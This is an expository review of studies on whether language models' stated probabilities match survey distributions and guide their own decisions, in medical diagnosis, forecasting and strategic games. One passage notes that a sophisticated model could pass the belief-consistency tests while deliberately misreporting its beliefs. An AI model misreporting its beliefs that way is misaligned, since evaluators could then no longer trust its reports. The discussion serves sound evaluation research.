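A predictor that does better on one measure of quality can do worse on another. Before training, the 3B version of the model was less accurate than the 8B version (49% against 54%), but it ranked cases better (AUC of 0.613 against 0.587) and had a lower calibration error. A simple rule based on each user's past share of likes was more accurate than either, at 59%, but its AUC was only 0.549.

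Choice frequency has been tested less against outcomes. *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2025) compared it with token probability as a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, using small Llama and Qwen models. Token probability had the higher AUC in all eight comparisons on two sets of medical questions, by 0.002 to 0.092. One would expect a modest advantage if choice frequency is a noisy estimate of token probability.

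### Describing how a population answers

Social scientists who simulate surveys want a model's answers to match the spread of opinion in a group. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares three ways of getting such a distribution: reading the token probabilities of the answer letters, having the model write a sequence of 30 simulated answers, and having it state a percentage for each option. The questions covered politics, values and interest in particular books.

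The error in this table is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's distribution and the real one, so lower is better:

| Model | Stated | 30 answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |

The raw token probabilities were less accurate than giving every option an equal share, which would produce an error of 0.363. They put nearly all the probability on one or two options. Rescaling them with a higher temperature removed most of the problem for the two OpenAI models but did little for Llama. This suggests that the OpenAI models' token probabilities were informative but too extreme.

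Meister and colleagues use the term "knowledge-to-simulation gap" for the difference between stating a distribution and producing answers from it. Part of the gap comes from the short sequences, since even 30 answers drawn perfectly from the real distribution would have an average error of 0.115.

Kambhatla and colleagues found the same ordering with newer models and three sets of survey questions, including one from the earlier study. Across the largest model from each of five families, stated distributions scored 80.1 out of 100, and distributions built from repeated choices scored 64.0. The researchers sampled only five answers, so every share had to be a multiple of 20%, which put the repeated choices at a disadvantage. On two of the surveys, however, the small OLMo model's sampled answers matched people better than its stated distributions did.

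The researchers then fitted a correction to real survey answers and applied it to held-out questions. The scores became almost equal, at 85.1 for stated distributions and 84.6 for repeated choices. On one survey, however, 9 of the 15 combinations of model and readout scored exactly 80.3 after the correction, probably because it gave nearly the same distribution whatever the model had answered. If so, the scores became equal because the readouts barely affected the corrected distributions, and this is not evidence that the readouts contain the same information and differ only in scale.

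### When sampling beats stating

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to current models and to behaviour as well as opinions. Nine of its tasks compare a model's distribution with a human one, using moves in economic games and answers to a personality questionnaire. The researchers obtained the sampled distribution by having the model predict one person at a time and pooling its answers. They obtained the stated distribution by asking the model a single question about the whole population.

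They measured the error with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Game moves run from 0 to 100 and questionnaire answers from 1 to 5. The table shows two of the tasks:

| Model | First move in a game, sampled | First move in a game, stated | Missing questionnaire answer, sampled | Missing questionnaire answer, stated |
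|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| OSim-8B | 21.9 | 11.9 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Across all nine tasks, the 13 general models that took both tests did better in 85 of 117 comparisons by stating the distribution than by giving sampled answers. Their sampled answers varied too little. In a game about taking risks, 12 of the 20 models in the benchmark had exactly the same error, 17.7, probably because they all gave the same number every time.

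The pattern changes when the prompt includes more information about each person. Sampling was more accurate than stating probabilities for 12 of the 13 general models when they predicted a missing questionnaire answer from the person's other 49 answers, and for 11 when they predicted people's ages from personality scores. Because different people give the model different prompts, even a model that always gives its most likely answer produces some variety. A single question about the population includes none of that information, so the comparison reflects differences in prompts as well as readouts.

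Huang and colleagues report that models trained on human behaviour, such as Centaur and OSim, tend to do better when sampled than when stating probabilities, the reverse of general models. The tendency is strong only for Centaur, which did worse on every task when it stated probabilities. It had the second-best average rank for sampled distributions and the worst for stated ones. The other three behavioural models tested both ways did better by stating in 14 of 27 comparisons.

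Centaur's training may explain this. It learned from the choices of individual people in psychology experiments, so its sampled answers vary about as much as people's do, with 93% of the human spread, compared with 53% to 70% for the leading general models. Training on individual choices doesn't require a model to write down percentages for a whole population.

A model that matches a population well also does not necessarily predict individuals well. Centaur ranked second of 20 on distributions but 18th on individuals, while Claude Opus 4.6 ranked ninth on distributions and third on individuals. Similarly, the retail study measures how well a model picks out the right customers, while a survey study measures how well it matches the overall distribution of answers, regardless of who gave them. Direct token probabilities can therefore beat other readouts in the retail study and do much worse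 than them in a survey study.

### Other people's opinions and the model's own judgement

A stated distribution that matches a survey shows that the model can describe other people's answers, but not that the format reveals what the model itself would judge or choose.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared models' answers with those of people in 66 countries. They used stated distributions because Meister and colleagues had found them more accurate than token probabilities or sequences of answers, but they did not repeat that comparison. They treated the stated percentages as the model's own opinions. Meister and colleagues, however, had measured how well models estimate the answers of human groups. Their result supports using stated distributions to describe those groups, but it doesn't show whether the distributions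 express a model's own opinion.

In one of the new results, GPT-5's match with Chinese survey answers rose from 0.835 to 0.895, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when the prompt told it to answer as someone from China. The model could evidently change whose views it described. Without that instruction, its percentages could be its own view, its estimate of what people in general think, or a mixture.

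In the bookkeeper's dilemma, a survey could check the answer to "What share of charity workers would tell the director?" A model might correctly write 0.70 but always recommend speaking privately to the colleague.

An evaluator who wants the model's own judgement should ask for it explicitly in the prompt, and can check the answer by asking about other people's judgements in a separate conversation. If the two sets of probabilities differ, the model is at least distinguishing between the questions. Identical probabilities are harder to interpret, because the model may share the majority's view or may only be reporting it.

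## Do models act on the probabilities they report?

A model that reports a 0.30 probability of heart disease may reasonably diagnose it in every run or in none, depending on its threshold. But if the model acts on the number, its reports and decisions should be consistent in ways researchers can test, even if they don't know how it weighs different kinds of mistake.

### Two conversations about one patient

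Yamin and colleagues built two such tests and applied them to the answers to their two-line prompt. The heart-disease cases came from hospital records and the diabetes cases from a US health survey. The cases of fever in children and colic in crying infants came from probability networks built by an expert in children's medicine. The models were GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, GPT-5 with minimal effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Testing each on all four conditions gave 16 pairs of model and condition, and each pair covered 200 cases with five repetitions.

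The model gave its probability in one conversation and its decision in another, where it could also say that it was unable to decide. The researchers classified each decision as diagnosing the condition, ruling it out or deferring. Using separate conversations prevents the reported probability from influencing the decision. Windschitl's students wrote down probabilities before betting, and doing so influenced their bets.

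### Does the diagnosis reveal more than the number?

The first test is for sufficiency. A report is sufficient if it contains everything the model knows about the patient's condition that affects its decision. Among patients with the same reported probability, those the model diagnoses should then be ill no more often than those it clears. In symbols,

A ⊥ θ | p

Here A is the action, θ is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, and p is the reported probability. The line means that A is independent of θ once p is known.

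Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.30 for each of 100 patients, of whom 30 are ill, and diagnoses the illness in 40 of them. If 12 of those 40 are ill, the rate is 30% among both the diagnosed and the rest, and the report passes. If 24 of the 40 are ill, the rates are 60% and 10%, and the report fails. The report is well calibrated in both cases, but in the second the model can distinguish between patients to whom it gives the same probability.

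Yamin and colleagues measured the leftover connection in two ways. One is conditional mutual information, the average over all cases of

ln [ P(A, θ | p) / (P(A | p) × P(θ | p)) ]

which is zero when the report is sufficient and positive otherwise. In the failing example it is about 0.147. The other measure comes from a statistical model that predicts who is ill, first from the report alone and then from the report and the action. In the failing example, adding the action would cut the average squared error from 0.21 to 0.15, or by 29%.

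| Model | Mutual information across the four conditions | Average cut in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.019 to 0.223 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.046 to 0.190 | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.035 to 0.206 | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.072 to 0.422 | 15.2% |

All 16 pairs failed by the first measure, mutual information, with intervals entirely above zero. By the second measure, adding the action clearly improved the predictions in only 8 pairs. The change in error ranged from a 3.5% increase (DeepSeek on crying infants) to a decrease of about 30% (Llama on diabetes). For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on fever, the mutual information was 0.145, but the predictions did not improve. Mutual information is hard to estimate from 200 patients, so the prediction results are probably the better guide to how much the reports leave out.

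A noisy report can fail this test even if the model acts on a sound belief. Suppose a model correctly judges that half its patients have a 0.8 chance of illness and the other half 0.2, and it diagnoses only the first half. It reports these probabilities for four patients in five but writes 0.50 for the rest. Among the patients with a report of 0.50, 80% of those it diagnoses are ill and 20% of those it clears are ill, so the report fails. Rounding has the same effect if a model writes 0.50 for both 0.48 and 0.52 but treats the two patients differently. The reports in this study varied between repetitions, so noise may account for some of the failures.

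Adjusting the reported probabilities to fit real outcomes did not help. When Yamin and colleagues did this with a rising step function, the mutual information went up in 15 of the 16 pairs. Replacing each number with another adds no information about the patient, and a step function loses some information by merging neighbouring numbers.

### Do choices follow the number?

The second test is for monotonicity, which means that choices shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. With two actions, the model should diagnose a condition at least as often when it reports 0.60 as when it reports 0.40. Deferral makes this harder to check, because a sensible model may defer most often in the middle, as in this invented example:

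| Reported probability | Rules out | Defers | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 30% | 70% |

Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action a weight, d, equal to its value when the patient is ill minus its value when the patient is healthy. If q(a) is the share of choices that go to action a, the weighted total

m = Σ q(a) × d(a)

must not fall as the reported probability rises, and it must rise whenever the shares change.

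The researchers don't know the weights, so a program looks for the set, scaled from 0 to 1, that makes the smallest step in m as large as possible. In the example, the best weights are 0 for ruling out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing. With these weights, the total goes from 0.15 to 0.50 to 0.85, and the smallest step is 0.35. A positive result means m is strictly monotonic. Zero means m never falls but sometimes stays flat when the choices change, and a negative result means no weights can make the choices consistent.

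With the real reports sorted into five groups, 9 of the 16 pairs showed strict monotonicity, with intervals entirely above zero, and six others were compatible with the weaker version. The only violation, Llama on fever, was tiny, at −0.011 (interval −0.018 to −0.005). No model clearly passed the strict version on diabetes.

A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Llama on crying infants had the largest mutual information of all 16 pairs and the largest monotonicity result, 0.266. Its choices moved in the same direction as its reports, but they also contained a good deal of information about the infants that the reports lacked.

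The monotonicity test doesn't require knowing who was really ill, so evaluators could adapt it to questions without correct answers. For dilemmas like the bookkeeper's, they could check whether a model picks an option more often in the dilemmas where it rates that option higher.

### What a pass would prove

Yamin and colleagues prove that a report passes both tests exactly when some roughly rational decision-maker could hold it as a belief and make the same choices. Such a decision-maker sets its choice probabilities q to maximise

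Σ q(a) × U(a) − C(q)

where U(a) is the expected value of action a under the reported belief, and C is a convex penalty that allows for some randomness. The value of an action can depend on whether the patient is ill, but not on the description of the patient. Without that restriction every pattern of choices would pass, because one could always suppose that the model happens to like diagnosing patients who fit a certain description.

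Passing is therefore weak evidence that a model holds the beliefs it reports. Yamin and colleagues call it "closer to failing to falsify the belief report" than to proving that the model holds the belief. A system that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass the sufficiency test. So would one that always deferred, because an action that never varies provides no information. A sufficiently sophisticated model could also pass both tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

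The researchers also tested whether the reports depend on how the prompt says they will be scored. In one version, the prompt said that evaluators would score the probability by its squared difference from the outcome, which rewards honest reports. For both GPT-5 settings and DeepSeek, the new answers differed from the old by 0.07 to 0.11, about as much as repeated answers to the original prompt differed from each other. Llama's answers changed by 0.22, compared with a normal variation of 0.10. Its diabetes reports varied by only 0.04 under the original prompt but changed by 0.25 when the prompt stated the scoring rule.

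A further check uses the law of total probability, here called the "law of iterated expectation". Suppose a model reports a 0.10 chance of diabetes for a patient who exercises and a 0.30 chance for one who doesn't, and estimates that 60% of such patients exercise. Its overall probability should be 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.18. If it reports 0.30, the error is 0.12, or 40% of the reported probability. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a statistical model trained on the correct probabilities, and no model was consistently best. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well here. Beliefs can guide actions reliably without obeying the rules of probability, as people's beliefs often do.

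### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat each report as a noisy measurement of a belief and infer the belief from many answers. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result.

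Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as a range or on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. The prompts let the model reason before answering and asked for one number instead of two lines.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each case has a single hidden belief z between 0 and 1. The numerical report varies around z. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability of "yes" follows

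logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)) and β is positive. Each decision prompt has its own α and β, but the belief has to be the same for all 16 prompts. If the answers had nothing in common, one number per case would predict them badly.

The likelihoods reported by the most capable models predicted their decisions well. Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's belief about each case from its three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then predicted the likelihood answers from the decisions in the same way. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models scored much lower. Representing the belief about each case with two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowing more complicated curves, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

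For the best models, the numerical report alone did nearly as well as all the other answers together, with over 90% of their predictive power above chance. For instance, if the other answers together ordered 90% of pairs correctly, the report alone would order at least 86% correctly. For weaker models, the report was a much poorer substitute.

This seems to clash with the failure of all 16 pairs in the sufficiency test. Smolin and Wilder ran a version of that test on their inferred beliefs. For highly capable models, the decisions added little information about the outcome beyond those beliefs, less than 5% on their measure. Combining 16 answers may explain part of the difference by removing noise that a single report contains. But Smolin and Wilder inferred each belief from all the answers, including the decision under test, which makes the test easier to pass. The models and tasks also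 differed, so the two results don't show how much of the original failure was noise.

### The right order on the wrong scale

A model can act on a consistent belief that differs from the probability it writes. To detect this, Smolin and Wilder stated the same decision rule in three ways. One prompt might tell the model to screen a patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 20%. Another says that missing a case is four times as bad as an unnecessary screening. A third offers a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. The usual formula gives a threshold of 1/(4 + 1) for the second and third prompts, which matches the 20% in the first. They also used thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

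The fitted curves show each model's actual threshold, the belief at which it answers "yes" half the time. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models tested, came closest to the instructed thresholds in all three versions. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B were further off, and their thresholds depended on the wording. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take an equivalent action described differently. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this, so it isn't necessarily an error.

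In an invented example, a weaker model has a belief of 0.40 that a patient has kidney disease, and the prompt sets a screening threshold of 20%. If the model's real threshold is 0.50 and β is 2, it screens the patient in only 31% of runs, compared with 88% if it used the instructed threshold with the same β. The model may still screen patients more often when its belief is higher. Its reports and decisions would then rank patients in the same order, but a stated 0.40 wouldn't mean what the instruction assumes.

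Such a model would pass the monotonicity test, which measures only direction. An evaluator could also use the model's reports to predict which patients it is more likely to screen. But an evaluator who predicted screening for every patient with a reported probability above the 20% threshold would often be wrong.

### Different reasoning, different beliefs

Separate conversations have a drawback for models that reason, because a model's reasoning can differ from one conversation to the next. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each domain, without giving a number. They then continued each piece five times, asking for a probability each time. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

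Reports and decisions also generally predicted each other better when both came from the same reasoning. When a model reports 0.70 in one conversation and rules out the disease in another, it may have reached a probability of 0.30 in the second. A gap between report and action can therefore arise when each is sound but they are based on different beliefs. Asking for both in one conversation avoids this problem, but the model may then choose an action just to match the number it has already reported.

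### Showing a model its own estimate

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested how models decide when the prompt states the probability. They used the same four conditions and models, and put the probability a model reported in one conversation into the decision prompt of another. The prompt said only that the probability "has been estimated to be" a certain value, without identifying the estimate as the model's own.

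The researchers first inferred the costs that best explain each model's decisions, including a fixed cost for deferring. With costs of 1 for a false positive, 3 for a false negative and 0.4 for deferring, for example, a model should rule out the condition at 0.10, defer at 0.30 and diagnose at 0.70. Consistency is the share of decisions that match the cheapest action under the fitted costs:

| Model | Patient description only | With the model's own estimate | With the correct probability |
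|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

Seeing the estimate made every model more consistent on average. The largest drop in a single setting was for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, from 98.6% to 72.0%. The 98.6% may not mean much, because some models deferred almost every time in some settings. If a model always defers, its decisions are perfectly consistent with a very low cost of deferral, whatever probabilities it reports.

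Putting a probability in the prompt also changed the costs implied by GPT-5's decisions, so the rise to 100% does not mean that the model was acting on its estimate all along. Models given a probability deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen, and the researchers refitted the costs each time.

Another result confirms that supplying the correct probability does more than correct a model's beliefs. If that were its only effect, the researchers could predict the benefit by putting the new probabilities into the model's old decision rule. Those predictions had a weak negative correlation with the real benefits (−0.26). When the researchers also let the costs change, the correlation was 0.75.

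Models were also poor at describing how much weight they give to each possible mistake. The weights they stated for each condition predicted between 24% (GPT-5 with minimal reasoning) and 58% (GPT-5 with high reasoning) of their decisions. An evaluator who has a model's probability therefore can't find out what the model will do by asking for these weights.

When told which costs to use, the models usually moved their implied costs in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5's implied costs moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Smolin and Wilder's results for GPT-5.6 Terra are better, perhaps because it is newer or because it had no option to defer. No model appears in both studies, so comparing the studies cannot separate these explanations.

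### When the correct probability is known

A model can make a bad decision because its probability is wrong or because it doesn't act on that probability. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes with problems where the correct probability and the costs are known. The model sees a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome. In separate conversations, it reports a probability for a new case and makes decisions about that case at nine cost thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9.

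If L(a) is the expected cost of an action under the correct probability, then

total loss = L(action taken) − L(best action)

belief loss = L(action the report implies) − L(best action)

residual = L(action taken) − L(action the report implies)

and the total loss is the sum of the other two. Suppose a false positive costs 3 and a false negative costs 7, so the threshold is 0.3. The correct probability is 0.4, but the model reports 0.2. Acting costs 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and holding back costs 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. The report implies holding back, for a belief loss of 1.0. If the model acts anyway, the residual is −1.0 and the total loss is zero. A model that ignores its own report can thus decide better than one that follows it.

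With no features or one, several leading models made no costly errors at any threshold when they reasoned. With five features, the losses were small but their sources differed. The figures are shares of the largest possible loss:

| Model | Total loss | Belief loss | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
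| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, no reasoning | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

GPT-5.5 reported probabilities about equally well with and without reasoning, but without reasoning it often took actions that didn't fit its reports. Gemini's actions were better than its reports implied. Some of the belief loss may come from models using a different but reasonable method. The correct probability is based on all past cases with the same number of active features, while a model might count only exact matches. When Sun and colleagues scored the answers against exact matches instead, the average total loss with five features fell by 25%.

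They then compared GPT-5.5's actions with its reports under three conditions:

| What the model sees when it decides | Agreement, no reasoning | Agreement, medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence, in a separate conversation | 87.0% | 98.4% |
| The evidence and its own report | 89.9% | 99.8% |
| Its own report only | 87.7% | 100% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.5 always chose the action that fitted the reported probability when it was given only that number. Its few mismatches in separate conversations therefore probably came from using a different probability for the decision. Without reasoning, seeing the number barely helped. The model may have had trouble applying the costs, or it may not have treated the number as its own belief.

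This fits the results for GPT-5, where seeing the estimate raised consistency by 25 points with high reasoning and by 5 with minimal reasoning. The 98.4% agreement in separate conversations is much higher than the 74.6% consistency in those results, but the tasks were easier to get right. Sun and colleagues stated the costs, offered no option to defer and averaged five reports, which removes some noise.

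Some models' decisions were not consistent with any single belief. A model that believes an event has a probability of 0.35 should act at thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and hold back at higher ones, so it should switch only once. With five features, GPT-5.5 switched only once in every case with reasoning and in 84% of cases without. Qwen3.6 did so in only 44.5%. When a model switches back and forth, an evaluator cannot infer a single belief from its decisions to compare with the probability it reports.

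### Better reports without better decisions

Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to see whether improving one part of the process improves the other. In one task, the model judged the chance of severe hail and decided whether to issue a warning. The table shows how much each kind of training changed the losses, so negative numbers are improvements:

| Rewarded for | Belief loss | Total loss, separate conversations | Total loss, report in view |
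|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reports | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Good decisions | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Both, in separate examples | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Accurate reports, then actions that fit them | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Training on reports made the reports much more accurate but barely improved decisions in separate conversations. The decisions improved only when the model could see its report. Training on decisions taught the model to issue warnings at the right times but did not much improve the probabilities it reported. The model may have learned to decide on warnings directly from the weather, without an intermediate step that its reports could describe.

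After the training in the last row, the model followed its reports well when they were in view, and its decisions improved greatly. In separate conversations, its decisions hardly improved. A single-conversation test that always shows the model its own number could therefore find close agreement between reports and actions that disappears in use, where no one asks for a number first.

### Beliefs and moves in games

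The least favourable results come from games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in a repeated two-action game, a form of poker and a game about finding a hidden impostor. The models had to infer something they couldn't see, such as how often the opponent played each action or which card they held.

The researchers asked the models for these beliefs in words, and also estimated them with linear probes, which are simple statistical models trained to predict the hidden fact from the network's internal activity. The probes' predictions were more accurate than the stated beliefs in four of five comparisons. However, because the probes were trained on the correct answers, they show what information is available inside a model. That information may not function as a belief.

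In the repeated game, the researchers compared each model's moves with the best response to its belief about the opponent's move. Suppose action A earns 6 if the opponent plays A and 1 if the opponent plays B, while action B earns 3 and 4 respectively. If the model believes the opponent has a 70% chance of playing A, its expected earnings are 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5 from A and 3.3 from B, so it should always play A. Best responses to the probed beliefs would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. That figure alone overstates the problem because it includes very small losses, such as those from playing A 99% of the time instead of always. But the researchers reached the same conclusion when they counted only each model's most likely action.

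The loss was also considerable. Llama's play captured 34.4% of the possible gain over random moves. If every game had equal stakes, that would mean choosing the better action about 67% of the time. Acting on the probed beliefs could have captured 96.2% of the remaining gain. Sobotka and colleagues found that models also underused the beliefs they stated in words, so the problem does not depend on the probes. Part of the underuse came from a preference for certain action letters.

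Changing a belief inside the network had only a modest effect on the model's moves. When the researchers shifted the model's internal activity towards a different belief about the opponent, its moves became closer to those it would make against such an opponent in around 70% of trials of the repeated game, compared with 50% expected by chance. Writing the probed belief into the prompt changed the moves much more but did not consistently raise the payoffs.

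These findings are hard to reconcile with the close agreement that Smolin and Wilder found, but the conditions were different. The game prompt limited the model to a one-letter reply, so it could not work out the best response in writing. GPT-5.5 without reasoning also gained little from seeing its own report. The game models were also smaller than the strongest systems in the other studies, and Smolin and Wilder's weaker models were far less coherent too.

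A model may also sometimes act without using the belief that an evaluator asks about. In one experiment, Sobotka and colleagues made the opponent's type harder to work out. In the hardest version, the larger models' beliefs about the type were least accurate, yet the models chose the best response more often than in the easier versions. The researchers suggest that the models may have used the opponent's past moves and the payoffs directly, without first identifying the type. If so, a model's stated beliefs about the type would be a poor guide to its moves, even if it reported them honestly.

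*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that, in a task with four possible directions, an agent's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled on one, while its reported beliefs were almost equally accurate before and after it settled (82.8% and 83.0%). The agent also leaned towards some moves before it had reasoned at all. When it eventually chose "right", it had initially given that move an average probability of 0.66, compared with 0.14 for "up" or "down" when it chose those. Its choice was therefore partly predictable from a habit that would not show in its reports about the world.
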